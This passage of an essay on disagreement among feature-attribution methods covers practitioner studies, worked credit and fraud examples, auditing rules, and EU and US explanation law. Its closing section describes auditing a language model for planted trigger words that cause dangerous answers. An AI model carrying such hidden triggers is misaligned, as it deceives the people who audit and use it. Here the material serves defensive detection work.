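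Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled disagreements at work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation, and five had no way to decide. The paper combines these two groups when it reports that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do. Because only 14 people answered, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from about 60% to 96%, and the participants weren't a random sample of practitioners.

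The remaining two used faithfulness metrics, which is the approach that follows from the hidden-error view. One participant in the main task would have combined the two lists, as in the consensus approach. Another said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's local behaviour, which is almost exactly the different-questions view. In the answers quoted in the paper, no one proposed the limited-information approach of changing the defendant's record and running the model again.

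### Using a tool without a hypothesis

To choose a method that fits their question, practitioners need to know what its scores mean, and many don't. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and either SHAP or a tool that displayed a model that adds up separate functions of each feature. They had built common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, as if filling in missing values with the average, so predictions jumped at that age.

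Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". In a follow-up survey of 197 people, only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on a plot explaining a single prediction. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but rated it about equally ready for deployment.

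In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had plots from SHAP or a similar tool spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem. The researchers think people stopped at the first answer that seemed good enough.

They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Raising one passenger's age from 37 to 70 doesn't change the prediction from survival to death, because the passenger travelled first class, but someone looking at SHAP plots might expect it to. The plots don't directly show the effect of such a change, while running the model once more does, so some of the lost accuracy may come from using the wrong method for the question.

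### Software and lending

Software developers use attributions to see why a model predicts that part of a program contains bugs. Roy, Laberge and colleagues (2022), in *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?*, studied disagreements between explanations of these predictions. Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that conflicting results from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown confuse and frustrate developers. They built a code editor add-on that merges the results into one view. Developers then don't have to choose between methods, but the merged scores can be as hard to interpret as any other average across methods.

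FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a more controlled comparison of lenders' explainability tools, covering tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The team checked whether the tools gave consistent information when used to answer the same questions about the same models, and expressed "cautious optimism" that such tools can help lenders. Fixing the question makes any remaining disagreement easier to interpret, though two tools may still use different baselines. In a related paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues judged tools by their usability, including how the tools affect lenders' ability to find less discriminatory models.

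### Showing people the disagreement

In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, LIME and a model's decision rules side by side, and treat contradictions as a reason to investigate. On the German loan data, TreeSHAP and LIME indicated that being middle-aged or older often lowered the predicted risk, while KernelSHAP showed almost no effect at those ages. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a user should first check that both use the same baseline and the same way of removing features, and that KernelSHAP had enough samples.

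Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise users to rely less on an explanation where the methods disagree. This is sensible when the methods should give the same answer, but in the fraud model it would lead an analyst to doubt two correct lists. The tool's own displays can also disagree when both are correct, because they measure different things. In a model of weather events, for example, the minimum height of an event appeared in many decision rules but had little effect on most predictions.

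Three specialists tried the tool. All agreed it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that seeing the disagreement changed anyone's trust.

Two other recent studies measured trust and understanding, but neither was about disagreement. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), as we would hope with biased models. One display plotted the output as a single feature changed, which is close to querying the model directly. People trusted this display the most, even though it scored 23.9 for comprehension, compared with 41.2 for LIME, so direct queries also need careful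 presentation.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to plots from SHAP, LIME and other methods raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of their trust by 0.26. Such text could make a user more confident in an attribution that doesn't answer their question.

### One loan, three questions

Suppose a bank's model adds up points for risk, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 30 or more:

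risk = 10 × missed payments + 20 if credit use is above 50% + 6 if the applicant lives in district Z

Credit use is the share of a person's credit limit that they have borrowed. One applicant has a missed payment, credit use of 80% and an address in district Z, so they score 36. On average, applicants have 0.5 missed payments. Of all applicants, 60% have credit use above 50% and 20% live in district Z, so the average score is 18.2.

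| Question | Contrast | Removal choice | Suitable method | Query the model directly if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant: what should I change? | The same applicant after a change they can make | A value they can reach, with the rest of the file fixed | Occlusion | The score may jump at a threshold |
| Regulator: does the model use nationality? | What we would expect without knowing the applicant's nationality | Conditional | Shapley values, with nationality on the list | Nationality is an input, or everyone's scores are available |
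| Developer: why is this score above average? | All applicants | Marginal | Shapley values | One entry is already under suspicion |

An applicant who was refused a loan needs to know what would flip the decision, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a separate question from attribution. Replacing credit use of 80% with 50% lowers the score by 20, to 16, so the bank would approve the loan. The gradient for credit use is zero, because a small change from 80% doesn't cross the threshold. Occlusion also gives zero if the replacement is 60%. An applicant who doesn't know where the threshold is should therefore run the model at several levels of credit use. The applicant also has to consider whether the rest of the file would stay fixed. For example, closing a credit card lowers the total limit, which can raise credit use.

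*The regulator.* Nationality isn't an input to this model, so marginal removal correctly gives it a score of zero. But suppose 20% of applicants are foreign nationals, 60% of foreign nationals and 10% of citizens live in district Z, and the two groups don't otherwise differ. The district rule then adds an average of 3.6 points for foreign nationals and 0.6 for citizens. If our applicant is a foreign national, learning their nationality raises their expected score by 2.4 points if we don't know the district, and by nothing if we do. The conditional Shapley value of nationality is the average of the two, 1.2.

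A regulator who can see everyone's scores has a simpler option. Comparing the groups shows a gap of 3 points, and rerunning the model with the same district in every file makes the gap disappear. If nationality were an input, the regulator could change it in every file and rerun the model. Checking one file wouldn't be enough, because a model may use nationality only for some applicants.

To explain why an applicant's score is 17.8 points above average, the developer can use Shapley values relative to all applicants, which are 8 for credit use, 5 for the missed payment and 4.8 for the district. If the same applicant scored 16 last month and the developer wants to explain the change, they should instead compare the two files and change one entry at a time.

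The developer's list could mislead the applicant. Suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. Correcting the record would lower the score by 10, from 36 to 26, and the bank would approve the loan. But an applicant who subtracted the missed payment's Shapley value of 5 would expect a score of 31 and another rejection, and might not bother to correct the record. Using KernelSHAP for every question, with marginal removal and the average applicant as the baseline, would give the developer a good answer but mislead the applicant, and the regulator would get a zero that hides the gap.

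### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who reports an attribution should also report ten things about it. They illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | Features, and how the display alters scores | 14 columns of credit data |
| 3 | Baseline | 1,000 records from the training data |
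| 4 | Removal choice or neighbourhood | Marginal removal |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6 | Mathematical properties | Completeness and six others |
| 7 | Sample size, random seeds and error | No sampling error |
| 8 | Randomisation test | Passed |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability metrics | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) |

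The checklist makes it much easier to see why two reports disagree, but this short example omits the stability metric that item 9 requires. The calculation is also exact only for the 1,000 records in the baseline, and another 1,000 could give slightly different scores.

A bigger gap is that no item requires the analyst to write down what the user wants to know. The first three items, under the heading "Specifying the Question", cover only the output, the features and the baseline. The example's settings would suit the developer in the loan case but could mislead the applicant, and a reader can't tell which of them the report is for. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and it doesn't restrict which methods people use.

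### Does it help to state the question first?

A bank that would rather not mention district Z could compare the applicant only with other people from that district. The district would then correctly get an attribution of zero. The bank couldn't quietly switch to this comparison if it had already put on record that it would explain why the applicant's score was above the average for all applicants.

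The protection depends on how precise the question is. "By how much would the score fall without the missed payment?" has one answer, 10. "Why is the score above average?" can have several, because in a model with interactions the analyst must also choose a rule for dividing joint effects. The analyst should therefore record the whole specification, as well as the question, before seeing any attribution scores.

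Stating a question first doesn't stop anyone from choosing a convenient one. The bank could ask whether the model reads nationality, truthfully answer no, and never look for the 3-point gap. It is safer for the person who needs the answer, here the regulator, to set the question.

A fixed question can also narrow an analyst's attention, which is a drawback when nobody yet suspects a fault. But a participant in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues said that "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". An analyst can explore first, write down the question that the exploration suggests, and then try to answer it using predictions they haven't yet examined.

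None of these studies tested whether stating a question changes which attribution people choose. Krishna and colleagues' online task could be adapted to test this by showing everyone the same pairs of attributions but giving only half the participants a question. If those with a question still chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time, whatever the question, habit would be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a question.

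## What disagreement means for auditing a model

A practitioner who picks an attribution method out of habit can switch later, but an auditor has to sign a statement about the model that other people will rely on. The statement might be that the model doesn't use nationality, that one decision depended on a missed payment, or that the model has no hidden shortcut. Attributions are much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

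### What a score can prove

In the fraud model, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.3·x₃, occlusion scores each of the first two warning signs at zero for a transaction that shows all three. Removing both lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, so together they account for most of the score, but an auditor who saw only the occlusion scores might conclude that the model doesn't use them.

Shapley values give each of these signs 0.5, which avoids the mistake here. They can still be zero for a feature that matters, as in the earlier model that returns 1 if exactly one of two criteria applies. So a zero from either method does not prove that the model ignores a feature.

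A nonzero score is stronger evidence than a zero score. If a model ignores a feature, changing that feature never changes the output, so its exact occlusion score and exact Shapley value with marginal removal must be zero. A single nonzero score from either method therefore shows that the model uses the feature. Shapley values with conditional removal don't support this inference, because they can give a nonzero score to an unused feature that duplicates one the model uses.

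To support a claim that a model doesn't use a feature, the auditor has to change the feature in many records and rerun the model. The result can depend on whether the auditor adds or removes the feature. Suppose the first two warning signs always occur together in the bank's records. Removing the first sign from a transaction that shows both never changes the output, but adding it to a transaction that shows neither raises the output by 1. If an auditor makes a particular change in 3,000 randomly chosen records and the output never changes, they can say with 95% confidence that the change would affect fewer than 0.1% of such records, but not that it would affect none.

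The claim that a decision "rested on" a feature can mean at least two things. The bank might not have flagged the transaction without that feature, or the feature might have been enough for a flag by itself. If the bank flags every transaction that scores at least 1, the answers for our transaction are:

| Warning sign | Flagged without it? | Flagged with it alone? | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
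| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An auditor can truthfully write that sign 1 was enough for a flag, but not that the customer would have avoided the flag without it. Neither list of scores shows both whether a sign was enough for a flag and whether the flag depended on it. If the auditor writes only that the decision "rested on" sign 1, the customer has to guess which one the auditor meant.

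Attributions are weakest as evidence that a model has no fault. They describe only the predictions the auditor chose to examine, and the auditor may miss a fault even in those. In the studies of human users, people who saw heatmaps often failed to reject faulty models.

### Four rules of evidence

Each position on disagreement implies a rule about what an auditor should accept. Two cases show where these rules can fail, one in which an auditor could miss a fault and one in which they could raise a false alarm.

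The nationality case comes from the proposed experiment, where the first two warning signs stand in for a customer's nationality. Occlusion hides this by giving both signs an attribution of zero.

In the age case, patients over 60 have blood pressure readings 10 points higher than equally ill younger patients, and a model corrects for this by subtracting 10 from their readings. A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 and an equally ill 70-year-old with a reading of 150 both get an output of 140. The 70-year-old's age has a score of −10 relative to a younger patient, so an auditor could wrongly report that the model underrates older patients' illness. Age is a suppressor variable here. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score for a protected attribute may mean only that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another feature.

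On the different-questions view, the auditor should fix the question and the specification before computing any scores. This works for both the bank and the medical model if the question is good. An auditor who asks "Does the score change if we remove every sign related to nationality?" will find that the bank uses nationality, and one who asks "Do equally ill patients get the same output whatever their age?" will clear the medical model. But the rule offers little protection against a fault that nobody has thought to ask about. An auditor who asks which single sign would lower the bank's score most if removed will get a correct answer, sign 3, and miss the use of nationality.

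The hidden-error view implies that an auditor should accept only methods that pass error checks. This rule would have excluded the faulty version of DeepLIFT, which gave large scores to features that couldn't affect the predicted probabilities. It would also catch Shapley values computed from too few samples. It doesn't help in the nationality or age cases, because every score in them is exact, and exact scores can still be used to support a false claim.

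Under the limited-information view, attributions provide leads, and the auditor confirms each one by changing inputs and running the model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues supports this rule, since complete and linear methods can't reliably show how a model behaves near an input. But this check misses any feature that never becomes a lead. An auditor who starts from the occlusion list will test sign 3, confirm that it matters and stop. Testing features in pairs would find the problem, and a model with 30 features has only 435 pairs. But it has 4,060 groups of three, so testing larger groups soon becomes impractical.

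Checking an attribution by intervention can also strengthen a false alarm. Changing the 70-year-old's age to 40 and leaving the blood pressure reading at 150 raises the output from 140 to 150, which seems to confirm that the model treats older people differently. Haufe and colleagues object that this change creates a patient who doesn't fit how the data arise, because age also affects blood pressure. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing. The intervention has found a violation if the law forbids the model to read age at all, but not if the law requires equal treatment of equally ill patients.

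The consensus rule does worst in the age case. The medical model is linear, so occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give age −10 when they use the same baseline, and their agreement makes the false alarm look more credible. In the nationality case, averaging occlusion and Shapley values ranks sign 3 first and the two prohibited signs below it. An auditor would learn more from the disagreement itself, because a gap between two exact methods that remove features in the same way indicates an interaction. In this case, the auditor would follow up by removing signs 1 and 2 together.

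### When the audited company chooses the method

These rules assume that the auditor wants to find the fault. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the person who provides the explanation doesn't want the fault found. They call a context cooperative if everyone wants the most useful explanation, as when developers debug their own model. In an adversarial context, the parties have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, expects the applicant to use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

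Suppose a regulator asks the bank to explain the flagged transaction. The bank can avoid drawing attention to the signs that stand in for nationality without lying. It can report occlusion scores, or Shapley values relative to transactions that already show the first sign. Both sets of scores are (0, 0, 0.3), and anyone who repeats either calculation will find it correct. The bank could defend three methods, four baselines and two removal choices, which give up to 24 specifications, but it has to publish only one.

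Bordt and colleagues argue that this ambiguity can't be removed, because a complicated model has no single correct local explanation against which to check the provider's. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that a provider can manipulate explanations. Error checks leave room for discretion too. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, point out that the metrics for evaluating explanations have no common standard and that their results depend on settings someone has to choose.

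Bordt and colleagues think an outside examiner would achieve little by testing the explanation. With limited access, the examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. With enough access to check more, the examiner could test the model's decisions directly and wouldn't need the explanation. They conclude that local explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts.

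This is convincing for the rejected applicant, who receives one explanation and can't run the model. It is less convincing for an auditor who can run it, compute several attributions independently and use them to decide what to test. More importantly, if the auditor selects the records, the baseline and the method, the bank can't search through 24 specifications for the most flattering one. But the auditor's own team may be less cooperative than it seems, since a developer's internal reviewers can be under pressure to approve a product on time.

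Bordt and colleagues say that when society is unwilling to give the company any discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models and use interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. Haufe and colleagues doubt that simple models solve the problem, because even a linear model can give a large weight to a suppressor. The fraud model fits on one line, and attribution methods still disagree about it. But a regulator who has the formula can work out the effect of any change, so the bank gains much less from choosing a favourable attribution.

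### Choosing the model also chooses the explanation

A company can choose the model as well as the attribution method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that 76.8% of prediction-equivalent model pairs differed on a top-three feature, as did 87.6% of the pairs that combined a tree-based model with a linear one. If several models are accurate enough, the company could deploy the one whose attributions look least troubling.

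The study compared explanations from five models trained on each dataset, using only cases where all five gave the same label (68.3% of test cases on average). "Prediction-equivalent" here means only that the models agreed on the case being explained. They may still treat other applicants differently, so different attributions may correctly describe different models.

Some of the gap may also come from the study's use of TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the linear one, since the two can remove features in different ways. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a linear one, a gap of 0.261. When the study used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap was only 0.078. The paper attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximation, but using the same method for every model may also have contributed.

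The paper's main evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement is an experiment with identical training data. XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, produced the same feature rankings whatever the random seed, while the correlation between its rankings and those of logistic regression averaged 0.369. The first result is less informative than it looks because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed would normally retrain the same model. Caraker and colleagues did find that rankings changed between boosted-tree models trained with different seeds.

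In the census data, for example, a fairness auditor who looks for "sex" among the top three features would question the logistic regression but pass XGBoost, whose top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation.

Clearing the XGBoost model could be a mistake. The values of "relationship" in this dataset include "husband" and "wife", so a model can learn most people's sex from it without reading the "sex" column. The auditor should change the "sex" column in every record to test whether the model uses it directly, and compare the predictions for men and women to find any difference in outcomes. Both tests have to use the model that the company deploys, because results for another model don't carry over, even if it has the same accuracy or makes the same predictions on the audited cases.

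The paper proposes a consensus rule for deciding when to give someone an explanation. Its reliability score, R(x), is the average rank correlation between the attributions of every pair of models that agree on the case x:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ), over all pairs i < j of the k models

Here φᵢ is the list of scores for model i and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The paper recommends reporting the explanation with confidence when R(x) is above 0.7, and treating no single explanation as definitive when it is below 0.5. When R(x) was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

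R(x) measures whether another model would get a similar explanation, which helps someone choosing between models but is poor evidence about the deployed model. The score can be high when all five models share a fault, such as relying on a hospital's tag, and low when the deployed model differs from the other four, even if its attribution is exactly right. In the paper's worked example, a criminal defendant has an R(x) of 0.38, and the case would go to human review. That may be sensible, but the reviewer still needs to know what the deployed model did.

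### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain could limit a company's discretion if they specified a question or a method. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those used for credit scoring. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

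Article 86 doesn't define "main elements". For the flagged transaction, they could be the signs that were enough for a flag, the signs whose removal would lower the score, or the signs that contributed most to the difference between its score and an ordinary transaction's. An attribution also can't describe the system's role in the procedure, such as whether an employee could overrule it. Günther and colleagues proved that common local explanations are, by their definition, uninformative about complex models. They find it hard to imagine that these explanations would satisfy Article 86 without additional information, such as a guarantee of stability.

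It is also unclear who can use this right today. According to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, that moved the requirements for high-risk systems on the list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone still began to apply on 2 August 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

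The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk yet. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 now might therefore first have to argue that it applies.

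The EU Court of Justice came closer to specifying a question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough. It added that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

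That is a question about intervention, which an auditor can answer by running the model on changed inputs. In the earlier loan example, a useful answer would be that correcting the wrongly recorded missed payment gets the loan approved. The Shapley values didn't show this. The judgment leaves open which data to change and by how much, and it doesn't require any particular method.

US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary allows lenders to identify these reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing mark. It also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

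The two comparisons can produce different reasons. In the loan example, credit use adds the most points relative to all applicants. Suppose the people who only just qualified also have high credit use and live in district Z, but have no missed payments, so they score 26. Relative to them, the missed payment adds 10 points and the other two factors add nothing, so the main reason changes from credit use to the missed payment. The lender can choose either comparison. The US rule is the most specific of the three about how to find the reasons, but it doesn't require lenders to use a particular baseline.

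### Language models

An auditor has to make more choices before computing any scores for a language model than for a credit model. A credit model returns one number, but a language model may write several pages, so the auditor has to decide which part of the answer to explain. The auditor also has to decide whether to treat words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt as the features. Seth and Sankarapu argue that current evaluation metrics don't capture the complexity of these models, which makes it harder to exclude faulty methods.

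Suppose an auditor has a 2,000-word prompt that made a model give a dangerous answer, and wants to know which words caused it. Deleting one word at a time takes 2,000 runs. Deleting one 50-word passage at a time, then testing each word in the passage that mattered most, takes 90 runs. If either of two code words is enough to cause the answer, both searches can miss them, as occlusion missed the first two warning signs. Testing every pair of words would take almost two million runs.

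Attribution could help by suggesting which words to delete together. In the tests with planted code words, KernelSHAP recovered most of the interactions between pairs of words that single deletions would miss. Integrated Gradients needs far fewer runs of the model but hardly detected the planted word "Bumfuzzle". An auditor who used it to narrow the search could therefore discard the right word at the start. Whichever method suggests the words, the auditor can delete them and rerun the model to see whether the answer changes.

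This helps only when the auditor already has a prompt that produces the fault. To support a claim that a language model has no hidden trigger, the auditor would need to search for new prompts, because an attribution can't score a word that isn't in the prompt.
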